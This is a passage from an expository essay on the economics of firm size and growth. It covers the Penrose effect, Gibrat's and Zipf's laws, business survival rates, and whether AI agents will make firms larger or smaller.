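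A 2007 study covered 118 investments by 92 Japanese manufacturers that entered the United States between 1978 and 1990. The average workforce grew by 186% between the first and fourth years and by 47% between the fourth and seventh. But the investments that grew faster at first also grew slightly faster later, with a correlation of 0.17, so there was no general Penrose effect.

Tan and Mahoney found that the link between early and later growth varied with how many experienced employees a company had sent from Japan. On average, these employees made up 10% of the staff at the company's first American operation in the industry. The study estimated that if a company sent nobody, 100 extra percentage points of early growth went with about 3 points less growth later. If the employees sent from Japan made up 24% of the staff, the same early growth went with about 13 points more growth later. Fast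 growth also led to a slowdown in industries where demand was hard to predict. This effect was weaker in companies with a longer history in Japan, which may have had better routines to pass on.

Penrose would have expected this pattern, because the people sent from Japan could teach local managers. It is harder to explain by chance than an overall slowdown would be, but the sample is small and the companies chose how many people to send. Those that sent more may have cared more about the investment and kept putting money into it.

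Tan and Mahoney also cite two studies from the 1990s that found American companies grew faster by franchising than by opening their own outlets. A franchisee manages the outlet, so the parent company has fewer managers to train. But franchisees usually also bring money, so a shortage of capital could explain the same result.

The remaining evidence is less direct. Chen, Kang and Butler (2018) found in *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* that a slowdown was more likely in listed Taiwanese manufacturers whose top managers had similar education, jobs and length of service. Managers with different backgrounds might handle a wider range of problems, but Penrose stressed shared experience, so her theory does not clearly predict this result.

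Gander (2010), in *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, asked whether the number of managers grows faster than the firm, as it might if expansion takes up a lot of their time. American occupational data for 2003 to 2006 strongly supported this over the alternative that both grow at the same rate. But firms would also need proportionately more managers if larger organisations were harder to run, and three years of data can't easily distinguish that limit on size from a limit on the rate of growth.

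### Buying managers along with their firm

Williamson objected that a firm can avoid this limit by merging, because the firms it buys bring managers who already know their own business and how to work with one another.

Penrose recognised that firms could grow by buying other firms, but thought the buyer's managers would still have to spend time fitting the two businesses together, which could slow the buyer's internal growth. The simple model can include this by replacing the time needed to train a recruit with the time needed to integrate an acquired manager. If integrating each one takes half of an experienced manager's year, buying a firm is no faster than hiring. If it takes a tenth of a year, the 20 managers with time to spare can absorb 200 others, and the firm can triple in size in one year. If the buyer leaves the acquired business completely alone, integration takes no time and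 there is no ceiling on the growth rate. Lockett and colleagues add that the acquired firm may have spare managers of its own.

Acquisitions had opposite effects on firms' internal growth the following year in the Swedish and Dutch studies. In Sweden, ten percentage points of growth through acquisitions raised internal growth by 0.84 points. In the Netherlands, the same amount lowered it by 0.09 points. But the Dutch effect was positive after two, three and four years, and over the four years together acquisitions raised internal growth by 0.21 points. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues conclude that integration strains a firm at first and helps it later. Profit growth improved only in the fourth year.

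The initial setback was much larger for small buyers, as one would expect if small firms have hardly any managers to spare. The coefficient was –0.114 for firms below the median size and –0.010 for larger ones. The study also reports that buying a moderately related business worked best, but the differences between types of acquisition are small compared with their margins of error.

These results support Williamson's objection more than the reply to it. A Dutch firm that expanded by ten percentage points through acquisitions lost less than a tenth of a point of internal growth the following year, far less than it had gained. Integration problems of that size would not stop a firm from growing quickly by buying others. They might be much greater for a firm that tried to triple in size every year, but hardly any of the firms in the study can have tried that. Only about 2% of the yearly observations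 included an acquisition, and the buyers presumably chose firms they thought they could absorb.

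## Gibrat's law and the distribution of firm sizes

Control loss, office politics and a shortage of managers should make firms past some size grow more slowly than smaller ones, or shrink. In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed instead that a firm's expected percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under this claim, known as Gibrat's law, a firm with 10,000 employees would grow on average by the same percentage as a firm with ten.

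### How equal firms become unequal

Gibrat also assumed that a firm's growth in one year has no bearing on its growth in the next, and that firms do not affect one another, according to *Scaling behavior in economics*, an article by a group of researchers around the physicist H. Eugene Stanley. If a firm starts at size S₀ and grows by g₁ in the first year, g₂ in the second and so on, its size after t years is

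Sₜ = S₀ × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₜ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Sₜ = ln S₀ + ln(1 + g₁) + ln(1 + g₂) + … + ln(1 + gₜ)

A sum of many independent draws approaches a bell curve, so the logarithm of firm size does too. Size then has a lognormal distribution, with many small firms and a few very large ones. If each year's draw has variance v, the variance of log size after t years is tv, which grows without limit.

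Suppose 16 firms start with 100 employees each. Every year, half the firms of each size grow by 50% and the other half shrink by a third.

| Employees (rounded) | 20 | 44 | 100 | 225 | 506 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms after two years | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Firms after four years | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

After four years, the largest firm employs 23% of all workers, up from 6%, and the five largest employ 64%. The firm with 506 employees outgrew the firm with 20 because it had four good years in a row, not because it was better managed.

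Under Gibrat's law, the gaps between firm sizes keep widening. A firm one standard deviation above the middle is about twice the median size after four years, five times after 16 years and 58 times after a century. *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?*, a study of European firms, recounts that the economist Michał Kalecki considered this endless widening unrealistic.

### How a lower bound produces a power law

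The spread of firm sizes stops widening if firms cannot shrink below a minimum size. Suppose firms can have 1, 2, 4, 8 employees, and so on. Every year, 10% of firms double, 20% halve and the rest stay the same, except that a firm with one employee cannot shrink. Firms with more than one employee have zero expected growth, because a 10% chance of gaining 100% offsets a 20% chance of losing 50%.

These firms settle into a stable pattern in which each size has half as many firms as the size below it. If 1,000 firms have one employee, then 500 have two and 250 have four. Each year, 50 of the firms with two employees double and 50 of the firms with four employees halve, so the number of firms of each size stays the same while individual firms keep growing and shrinking.

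This is a power-law tail, in which the share of firms larger than s is proportional to s^(–ζ). The exponent ζ is 1 here because doubling s halves the share of firms larger than s. Economists call this case Zipf's law.

Gabaix (2008), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, explains why the exponent should be near 1 without any fine-tuning. Let γ be a firm's size next year divided by its size this year, with both sizes measured relative to the average firm. A stable power law requires that

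E[γ^ζ] = 1

where E means the expected value. Firms as a group cannot outgrow the average firm, so the expected value of γ is about 1, and the equation then holds when ζ is 1. The exponent is slightly higher in practice because firms at the lower bound can only grow, which means that the others must on average fall slightly behind.

A small reduction in the expected growth of firms above the minimum size makes very large firms much rarer. If only 6% of firms doubled each year instead of 10%, expected growth above the minimum size would be –4% and the exponent would be 1.7. About 6 firms in a million would then be at least 1,024 times the minimum size, compared with almost 1,000 in a million under Zipf's law.

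Entry and exit can replace the lower bound. If firms close at random and new small ones take their place, the tail again follows a power law, and it is thinner when firms close more often.

Herbert Simon proposed a different mechanism in 1955. In the version Gabaix describes, newcomers to a country found a new city with probability π, and otherwise join an existing city with a probability proportional to its population. The same process can describe workers founding or joining firms. It gives an exponent of 1/(1 – π), which is near 1 if newcomers rarely found new cities. But it requires the number of cities to grow faster than the existing cities, and it makes large cities grow much too steadily.

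### Counting American firms

Until 2001, most studies of American firm sizes used companies listed on the stock market, which represent small firms poorly. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used census data on about 5.5 million firms in 1997. He sorted those with employees into size classes, each about three times as wide as the one before, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of firm size and the number of firms. The slope was –1.008, almost exactly the –1 that Zipf's law predicts. Measuring size by revenue gave –1.039, and data for 1992 gave similar results. Gabaix reports an exponent of 1.059 from the published version of the article.

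The table adds up Axtell's size classes and compares them with Zipf's law, fixed so that the two agree at 365 employees.

| Employees | Firms at least this large in 1997 | Number under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,821,940 | 8.1 million |
| 5 | 2,183,870 | 1.6 million |
| 41 | 266,060 | 199,000 |
| 365 | 22,311 | 22,311 |
| 3,281 | 2,499 | 2,482 |
| 29,525 | 232 | 276 |
| 265,721 | 6 | 31 |

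Over most of this range, multiplying the minimum size by nine leaves roughly a ninth as many firms. The shortage of very small firms is partly because the census count left out 15.5 million businesses with no employees. When Axtell included them, the slope was –0.963.

Workers are therefore spread fairly evenly across firms of very different sizes. In 1997, firms with 10 to 99 employees had 26% of all employees, those with 100 to 999 had 19%, those with 1,000 to 9,999 had 18%, and those with 10,000 or more had 25%. In a later paper, *Firm Sizes* (2006), Axtell pointed out that it is hard to define a "typical" firm in such a distribution.

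The shortage of very large firms is harder to explain. If Zipf's law held for the largest firms, the biggest American firm would have had about 8 million employees, but none had even 800,000. Even with an exponent of 1.059, the biggest would have had almost 5 million. Gabaix suggests that antitrust law may explain why the largest firms depart from the pattern. A limit on firm size could have the same effect, and so could a lack of time, since random growth takes very long to produce the largest firms. Walmart and Amazon have since passed 800,000 employees, although their published totals include workers abroad, so 800,000 was probably not a fixed limit.

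### Whether the tail is really a power law

Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, argued that Axtell's method makes the fit look better than it is. His regression had only 13 data points and gave the class with six firms the same weight as the class with more than a million. When they repeated the regression on their own census data, they got almost the same slope, so the disagreement was not due to the data.

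They then used maximum likelihood, which finds the curve that makes the observed firm sizes most probable. The best-fitting exponent for the whole population in 1997 was only 0.61. When they included only firms above a minimum size, it was 1.12 for a minimum of 50 employees, 1.01 for 500 and 1.23 for 10,000. In a true power law, the exponent would be the same whatever the minimum. A lognormal curve fitted better than a power law except when the minimum was between about 25 and 300 employees.

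But the lognormal curve does badly on a different test, which is how many people work in very large firms:

| | Firms with 1–4 employees, share of all firms | Firms with 10,000 or more employees, share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Census data, 1997 | 54.8% | 24.7% |
| Axtell's power law | 81.9% | 36.6% |
| Power law fitted to all firms | 62.6% | 99.9% |
| Lognormal | 54.9% | 0.2% |
| Lognormal times power law | 55.8% | 15.6% |

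In the last row, a firm's size is the product of two random numbers, one drawn from a lognormal distribution and the other from a power law, which might represent the firm's productivity and the demand for its products. Kondo and colleagues prefer this combination, and *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), the published version of their paper, reaches the same conclusion.

Zipf's law is not exact, but it is a useful approximation for medium-sized and large firms. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) found it a very good but imperfect fit in every year from 1996 to 2020, both for the whole economy and for agriculture, industry and services separately. A limit on firm size would show most clearly among the very largest firms, which all of these curves fit poorly.

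### Small and young firms grow faster

Tests of Gibrat's law must account for firms that close. Suppose every firm, whatever its size, is equally likely to grow or shrink by 20%, but half of the small firms that would have shrunk close instead. Average growth will be 6.7% among the surviving small firms and zero among the large ones, so anyone who studies only the survivors will wrongly conclude that small firms have better prospects.

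Evans (1987) allowed for this in a study of all firms in 100 American manufacturing industries. Growth still fell with firm size, and it fell with age too. Bronwyn Hall's 1987 study of listed manufacturers also found that the law failed mainly among smaller firms. Temporary swings in employment may exaggerate the effect, as they do in tests of the Penrose effect.

Evans found that growth rates fall as firms get larger, but that this effect weakens with size. If diseconomies of scale were the cause, the effect should strengthen, because large organisations would become steadily harder to run. A more natural explanation is that new firms often start below an efficient size and grow quickly until they reach it.

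Counting closures can reverse the result. *Scaling behavior in economics* cites research in which average growth rose modestly with size among firms with more than one unit, because larger firms failed less often, but fell with size among single-unit firms.

Later tests have not settled whether the law holds. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik describe their results for small service industries as mostly inconclusive, with the law tending to hold in the Netherlands but not in Italy. *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026) reports that in American census data, the rates at which firms add and cut jobs are both about 10% a year at every firm size. This fits the law well, though the totals mix young and old firms. By the time of Sutton's review, *Gibrat's Legacy* (1997), studies of entry had changed how economists thought about firm growth. The law now serves mostly as a benchmark,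 which describes the average growth of large, established firms fairly accurately but that of new firms poorly.

### Large firms grow more steadily

A stricter version of Gibrat's law holds that growth is equally unpredictable at every size. This version fails clearly. Stanley and his colleagues reported in 1996 that the standard deviation of growth rates, σ, falls with size according to

σ ∝ S^(–β)

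*Statistical models for company growth* reports a value of about 0.18 for β, the exponent that describes how quickly the variation in growth rates shrinks as firm size increases. The relation holds for firms whose sizes differ by a factor of up to a million. The 1997 article found a β of 0.20 ± 0.03 for sales.

If a large firm were a bundle of equal and independent small businesses, good years in some would largely offset bad years in others, and β would be 0.5. Suppose the growth rates of small firms have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. For firms 100 times larger, the standard deviation would be 4 points if their parts were equal and independent, and 40 points if the stricter form of Gibrat's law held. With β at 0.18, it is about 17 points.

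Large firms are therefore much less stable than one would expect from their size. One possible reason is that head office makes the same decisions for every division, so the divisions succeed or fail together. But *The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates* (2009) shows that exponents between 0.14 and 0.20 can arise even if a firm's products are independent, because a few products usually bring in most of its sales. So the evidence on volatility does not show that head offices interfere too much.

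Gabaix cautions that the data come from listed companies. Small companies often go public because they hope to grow very fast, so small listed firms may be unusually volatile.

### What a heavy tail implies about limits

It is unlikely that most firms face the same sharply U-shaped cost curve. If every firm had its lowest costs at, say, 300 employees, competition would push firms towards that size and the counts would bunch around it. Axtell's counts show no such bunching. A mixture of industries with different best sizes could hide the bunching, but the Brazilian study found roughly the same pattern within agriculture, industry and services.

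In 1958, Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini argued that above some minimum size, a firm's costs per unit are roughly constant. Larger firms then have no cost advantage or disadvantage, so size should not affect a firm's growth rate, and random growth produces the heavy tail in the distribution of firm sizes. This fits the long flat bottom that many studies of cost curves have found.

The same tail can arise even if every firm has a real limit, as long as the limits differ. In Lucas's model, Maria had twice Tom's managerial talent and employed four times as many workers. Suppose that the number of managers above a given level of talent falls to a quarter each time that level doubles. The number of firms above a given size then falls to a quarter each time that size quadruples, which is Zipf's law. Each firm is still at its best size and would be worse off if it grew.

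This explanation requires talent to have exactly the right distribution, but another version does not. Suppose each firm has its own best size, and new products, managers or technologies raise or lower it by a random percentage each year. A firm that stays at its best size will follow Gibrat's law, even though it is always at its limit. *Systematic Differences* (2017) also develops a theory in which lasting differences between firms are compatible with Gibrat's law. Random growth is therefore good evidence against a fixed limit shared by all firms, but hardly any against limits that vary between firms and change over time.

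The steadier growth of large firms gives another reason to doubt that they have no disadvantage at all. Gabaix's formula for the exponent at size S, ignoring entry and exit, is

ζ = 1 – 2g/σ² + (change in ln σ² per unit change in ln S)

where g is expected growth relative to the average firm. If σ falls in proportion to S^(–1/6), as Gabaix summarises the evidence, the last term is –1/3. Large firms that grew as fast as the average would then have an exponent of about 0.67, and there would be far more giants than there are. An exponent of 1 requires g to equal –σ²/6. For a firm whose growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is about –0.7 points a year.

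A handicap that small would be very hard to detect in the growth rates of individual firms, but over a century it would halve a firm's size relative to the average. The calculation depends on the evidence from listed companies and does not identify the cause, which could be anything from bureaucracy to antitrust law. It does show that the distribution can have a tail close to Zipf's law even if large firms are at a slight disadvantage.

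### A century of rising concentration

If limits on firm size change over time, the share of business held by the largest firms should change too. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) measures this share using tables that the US Internal Revenue Service has published since 1918. The tables group companies by size, so the researchers estimated where the cutoffs for the top 1% and top 0.1% fall within the groups.

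| Share of the American corporate total | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by assets, 1931–2018 | 70% | 97% |
| Top 0.1% by assets, early 1930s–2018 | 47% | 88% |
| Top 1% by sales, 1959–2018 | 60% | 80% |

The number of corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% contained more than 12 times as many companies by the end. An influx of tiny companies could therefore have raised the top 1%'s share without any change among the large ones. But the top 1% also grew relative to the rest of the top 10%, a comparison that tiny companies should hardly affect, and the share of the 5,000 largest businesses rose too.

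Rising concentration does not by itself prove that the limits on firm size have loosened. The 16 firms in the earlier example became much more unequal in size through luck alone. Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) describes a model in which the upper tail of the size distribution grows steadily thicker as an economy develops, even though Gibrat's law holds at every date.

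Luck explains the timing of rising concentration less well. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Something seems to have made large firms more competitive in different industries at different times, and new technology is an obvious candidate. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) reports similar long-run increases in ten advanced economies. Manufacturing concentration began rising earlier in countries that industrialised earlier, which also suggests a common economic cause.

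In the countries Ma and colleagues studied, the top 1% of firms by sales made about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% in the 2010s. The top 1% by number of employees, however, employed roughly half of all workers throughout the twentieth century.

One would expect this if directing more people were the hardest part of growing, but also if machines became cheaper and large firms bought more of them, which is the explanation Ma and colleagues suggest. In retail and wholesale trade, which were harder to automate, the largest firms' share of employment rose almost as much as their share of sales. Whatever kept the workforces of large retailers small in the middle of the century was therefore not a permanent limit on how many people one firm can manage.

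## How often firms die, and what their deaths limit

Random growth takes a long time to produce a very large firm, and many firms close long before then. How far this explains why most firms are small depends on how the risk of closing changes as a firm ages, and on what happens to its business after it closes.

### How long new businesses last

About 78% of new American businesses survive their first year, 51% survive five years and 35% survive ten, according to LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis of federal data up to March 2025. Around 13% survive 30 years (Sherwood News, 2025).

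These figures count establishments, meaning single business locations, so when a chain closes one shop, that counts as a death even though the firm survives. They also miss some very early deaths, because a business enters the data only if it is still open in its first March (Utah Department of Workforce Services, *Establishment Turnover in Utah*, 2025).

The hazard rate is the probability that a firm alive at the start of a period disappears during it. The table shows this rate for establishments that opened in the year to March 2013, calculated from US Bureau of Labor Statistics survival figures.

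| Year of life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still open at the end | 79.6% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 55.3% | 50.6% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 39.9% | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Hazard rate | 20.4% | 13.4% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% |

An establishment's risk of closing falls by more than half in its first five years and then declines slowly. By 2017, about 4% of the surviving establishments that had opened in the year to March 1994 were closing each year.

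Established British companies have disappeared at a similar rate to American businesses near the end of their first decade. *Corporate Darwinism* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2021) describes a study of 1,513 companies on the stock exchange in 1948, of which 19 survived the next 70 years. If the hazard rate was constant, it was about 6.3% a year, and half the companies had gone after 11 years.

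### The mortality of listed companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

Thousands of these companies were still alive when the data ended. Leaving them out would make lifespans look too short, because the longest-lived companies are the most likely to be left out. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that calculates survival separately for each year of life. If 1,000 companies enter their fifth year and 60 die during it, 94% survive that year. A company that had been listed for only four years when the data ended counts as a survivor of those four years and then drops out of the calculation. Multiplying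 the yearly survival rates gives the share of companies that reach each age.

This gave a half-life of 10.5 years, meaning half the companies disappeared within that time. Two other methods that included the survivors gave 10.8 and 11.9 years, while leaving the survivors out gave only 7.0. A half-life of 10.5 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of ln 2 / 10.5, or about 6.6% a year.

Daepp and colleagues concluded that the hazard rate hardly changes with age, so a company listed for thirty years is about as likely to disappear next year as one listed for three. They found much the same pattern in every business sector, except that fewer companies than expected died in the first few years after listing. The evidence for very old companies is weaker. To fit the data, they had to let their survival curve level off above zero. Taken literally, their curve for 1975 to 2009 has the hazard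 rate falling from about 7% at listing to about 3% after twenty years. The levelling off may partly reflect the short period covered, but it is some reason to think old companies are safer than a constant rate suggests.

Small differences in the hazard rate greatly change how many companies survive for centuries. The paper uses a rate of 10% to calculate that, out of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would survive for a century and none for two. At 6.6%, which fits the paper's own half-life better, about 136,000 would survive for a century and 185 for two.

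The nearly constant hazard rate among listed companies is compatible with the steep early fall among new businesses because the two samples pick up firms at different points in their lives. The federal data include a business such as a sandwich shop soon after it hires its first employee, while the stock-market data include a company only after it has grown enough to sell shares to the public. That sale raises money that can carry the company through several bad years. Most firms that die young never go public. By their eighth to tenth years, establishments close at about the rate at which listed companies disappear.

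The stock-market data also show that small firms are at greater risk, since companies that were larger when they entered the data tended to last longer.

### Closure, bankruptcy and acquisition

Few businesses that close go bankrupt, and some close without any financial failure, as when an owner pays the bills and retires. Founder Reports' *Business Failure Statistics* gives 25,960 business bankruptcy filings in the United States in the year to March 2026 and about 1.2 million establishment closures in 2024, or one filing for every 46 closures. The comparison is rough, because one bankrupt chain can close hundreds of shops, while another may cut its debts in court and keep trading.

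Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the deaths of listed companies that Daepp and colleagues studied, compared with 4.5% for bankruptcy and 3.5% for liquidation, in which a company sells its assets and shuts down. Another 15.2% of the companies left the stock market, and 28.0% had a cause recorded only as "other".

When two furniture makers with 100 employees each merge, the statistics may record that one of them died, although nobody has lost a job and the remaining firm is twice as large. The merger removes one firm that might have become a giant, but brings the other closer to becoming one. Even when Kongo Gumi, then reputedly the world's oldest company, went into liquidation in 2006 after more than 1,400 years, another company bought its assets.

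The right death rate to use therefore depends on the question. Listed companies lose their separate existence at a rate of about 6.6% a year, of which bankruptcy and liquidation account for about 0.5 percentage points. Counting every company that left the stock market or died of "other" causes as a failure would raise the failure rate to about 3.4%. The true rate is probably between 0.5% and 3.4%, though some mergers rescue companies that were about to fail.

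Daepp and colleagues suggest that the average merger neither creates nor destroys much value. They reason that firms have already settled at the boundaries Coase described, and that a constant risk of being acquired is consistent with this, but that constant risk is equally consistent with almost any other view of mergers. If every merger doubled the value of the companies involved, the risk of being acquired could still be the same at every age.

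### How deaths shape the distribution of sizes

Suppose the same number of firms open every year, all at size 1. Each grows at a rate g for as long as it lives and has a constant hazard rate d. Of the firms alive at any moment, a share e^(–dt) are older than t years. A firm reaches size s after ln(s)/g years, so the share of firms larger than s is

e^(–d · ln(s)/g) = s^(–d/g)

This is a power-law tail with exponent d/g. If d is 6.6% and g is 6%, the exponent is 1.1, close to the 1 in Zipf's law. The table shows how many firms in a million would exceed various multiples of their starting size.

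| Hazard rate | Growth rate | Exponent | Over 10 times | Over 100 times | Over 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 6% | 1.1 | 79,000 | 6,300 | 500 |
| 6.6% | 3% | 2.2 | 6,300 | 40 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3.3% | 6% | 0.55 | 282,000 | 79,000 | 22,000 |

Halving the hazard rate would produce 44 times as many firms at the largest size. That could not last, because whenever g is larger than d, the growth of surviving firms adds more to a generation's total size than deaths remove, and each generation would eventually outgrow the economy.

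Deaths make large firms rare but do not limit how large a firm can grow. A firm that has grown a thousandfold has the same 6.6% risk of dying in the next year as a new firm and, if it survives, grows by the same 6%.

The growth rate of 6% is only an assumption, but the federal data allow a rough check. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), the survivors of that year's new establishments averaged 22.7 employees in 2017, about three times the whole group's average at the start. Over those 23 years, the number of establishments fell by about 7.5% a year and the survivors' average size grew by about 5% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of 1.5. In the last two years the rates were lower, at about 4.1% and 3.4%, and the exponent was 1.2. Older establishments therefore close at a lower rate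 but grow more slowly, and the two changes nearly cancel out in the exponent. Some of the increase in average size comes from small establishments closing, and a firm can also grow by opening new locations, so neither exponent is a precise estimate for firms.

The formula is less accurate about which establishments employ the most workers. Grimoldby (2026) reports in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* that American establishments that opened before March 1993 made up 14% of the total in 2025 and employed 38% of workers. With a 6.6% hazard rate and 6% growth, the formula predicts that they would make up 12% of establishments, which is close, but employ 83% of workers. Most old establishments evidently stopped growing long ago.

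Some firms also grow far faster than 6% a year. At that rate, a firm that started with one employee would need 237 years to reach Amazon's 1.5 million, which Amazon reached in about three decades. Growth that varies at random, as in Gibrat's law, can account for such firms. If each firm's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around an average of 6%, a lucky firm can become very large while it is still young, and the exponent falls only from 1.10 to about 1.07.

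### Why firms die

A firm may do its work as well as ever and still fail because a rival has found a better way to do it. Daepp and colleagues describe a theory by Jesper Sorenson and Toby Stuart, who called this a liability of obsolescence. As a firm ages, it becomes more efficient at one kind of work, and this specialisation makes it more vulnerable when customers want something else.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained in 1984 why such a firm often fails to adapt. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability comes from routines, which are hard to change. A furniture company that has spent twenty years selling through shops has buyers, warehouses and pay schemes designed for shops. If it switches to selling online, it loses the benefit of its old routines before it has learned new ones, so for a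 while it is nearly as fragile as a new firm. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance to change structural inertia, and thought that trying to overcome it could kill a firm.

Neither the federal data nor the stock-market data show that old firms are at greater risk of death than young ones. They should be if inertia were the main cause. Inertia could still be common if experience, savings and loyal customers offset it, but the survival figures cannot separate these effects.

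Debt can cause a firm to fail in a year it would otherwise have survived. Suppose two firms each have sales of $10 million and costs of $9 million, and one also owes $800,000 a year in interest. If sales fall by 3% and costs stay the same, both firms earn $700,000 before interest. The firm without debt still makes a profit, but the other firm's earnings are $100,000 less than the interest it owes.

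Shocks often hit many firms together. Oil prices were very low between March 2015 and March 2016, and 23% of the surviving mining, oil and gas establishments that had opened in the year to March 2013 closed during that period, compared with 11% of survivors from the same cohort across all industries. The year of opening matters too. The highest regional first-year closure rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has recorded is 28.6%, for establishments born in 2008 in the south-eastern coastal states, and the lowest is 15.4%, for those born in 2021 on the Pacific coast. A large firm can survive the loss of one branch, but its size protects it less against something that damages every branch at once. A fault shared by all the copies of an AI agent might likewise damage them all at once.

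### Selection or chance

Many economists and sociologists see the death of firms as selection, in which competition removes badly run firms. The falling hazard rate among new businesses seems to support them. Suppose half of all new firms are weak and have a 30% chance of closing each year, the rest are strong and have a 5% chance, and neither group improves. The overall hazard rate still falls from 17.5% in the first year to 9.5% in the sixth and 6.1% in the eleventh, because fewer of the remaining firms are weak. These rates are fairly close to the actual figures. Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler, who studied West German businesses, also thought that selection explained the high mortality of new firms more than firms' learning with age did.

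But chance can produce a falling hazard rate even among firms that are all equally good. Suppose every firm starts with savings of $3 million, gains or loses $1 million each year with equal probability, and closes when the money runs out. No firm closes in the first two years, and 12.5% close in the third. After that, firms can run out of money only in odd-numbered years, and the hazard rate falls to 10.7% in the fifth year and 9.0% in the seventh, because the remaining firms have mostly been lucky and built up savings. The early years without closures resemble the pattern Brüderl and Schüssler found in Germany, where firms were relatively safe just after their founding, and the one Daepp and colleagues found in the years after listing. The example also explains why firms that start with more money last longer, whether or not they are better managed.

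Companies would have a constant hazard rate if they died purely at random, but also if selection made the survivors stronger while their products became obsolete at about the same speed. To tell selection from chance, researchers need to measure how well firms are run before they die. Competition does not remove badly managed firms everywhere. For example, among the Indian textile mills that Bloom and colleagues studied, badly managed ones survived behind tariffs. Also, a business that opened just before a recession did not necessarily have worse managers than one that opened just after it.

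Chance and selection surely both contribute to firm deaths, and how much death limits the best firms depends on the balance between them. If death is mostly chance, even a very well-run listed company has a half-life of about ten years, but if it is mostly selection, such a company is in much less danger than the average rate suggests. With a hazard rate of 1% a year instead of 6.6%, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, and if it grew 6% a year, it would by then be 64 times its original size.

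## Whether AI makes firms larger or smaller

A firm that people own and run can use AI to deal with other firms or to direct its own work. Coase's theory does not determine which use matters more. As the earlier numerical example showed, a firm shrinks if only the cost of using the market falls, grows if only the cost of directing work falls, and can stay the same size if both fall. Economists who expect AI to make firms smaller think it will mainly reduce the cost of using the market, while those who expect larger firms think it will mainly reduce the cost of directing work.

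### Buying more from other firms

Much of the cost of using a market is people's time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could search, bargain and write contracts very cheaply, and that firms might then buy things they now make. A purchasing manager may have time to get three quotes for a batch of table legs, while an agent can compare hundreds. The agent can also start bargaining months earlier and keep going for longer, because it uses computing power instead of an employee's time.

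This requires an agent that knows what the buyer wants and acts on it. Buyers often can't list everything they care about, and an agent supplied by an online marketplace may steer them towards what the marketplace prefers to sell. Shahidi and colleagues also leave aside how AI might change production costs, so their argument covers only part of the choice between making and buying.

Even the cost of using the market might not fall. Suppose a furniture maker used to receive ten bids for a delivery contract and spent $5 reading each one. If suppliers' agents now send 1,000 bids, reading them all costs twice as much, even at ten cents each. Many employers already report several times as many job applications as in previous years. Many economists also expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making comparison easy, but the differences persisted, partly because sellers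 found ways to make comparison harder.

Faster search also does little to prevent hold-up. An agent might find the best supplier of car doors in seconds, but once that supplier has built a press for one model, the supplier and the carmaker can still demand better terms from each other.

### The headless firm

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes what an economy with very cheap contracting might look like. A customer tells an AI interface what they want, the request passes through a thin layer of shared technical standards, and specialised agents from many companies compete to do the work. The standards make costs grow more slowly as suppliers are added. Connecting every supplier's software directly to every other's takes 45 connections for 10 suppliers and 4,950 for 100. If each supplier connects once to a shared standard, 100 suppliers need only 100 connections.

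Somebody still has to check the work. In their model, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

where b and d are constants. The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. It grows slowly if the same tests can be used again and again, which makes γ less than 1. The second is the cost of checking that the pieces fit together, and q is the share of suppliers whose work has to fit. Suppose b and d are both 1, γ is 0.5 and q is 0.1. A task with 4 suppliers then costs 3.6 to check and one with 16 costs 29.6, about eight times as much. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect headless firms to do well in work such as research and analysis, where people can easily review the results, but not in settling payments or running safety-critical machinery.

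The paper also describes how AI could make firms larger. Automated reports could reduce the control loss in Williamson's model, and automated supervision could let each manager oversee more people. The paper predicts that firms will grow in industries where knowledge changes slowly, such as logistics and manufacturing. It predicts that they will shrink in medicine, law and software, because a firm that does everything itself must keep updating all its methods, while an outside specialist can spread the cost of updating over hundreds of clients.

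If keeping up with changes in the law costs $1 million a year, a specialist with 200 clients can recover it by charging each of them $5,000. But if one of those clients is a large company, it could own the specialist and let it keep serving the other 199. The argument therefore explains only why one organisation should do the updating for many customers. To show that this organisation should be independent, it would also need some disadvantage of common ownership, such as rivals refusing to buy from the company's subsidiary. Klein and Wieczorek have not tested their predictions, and they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of system.

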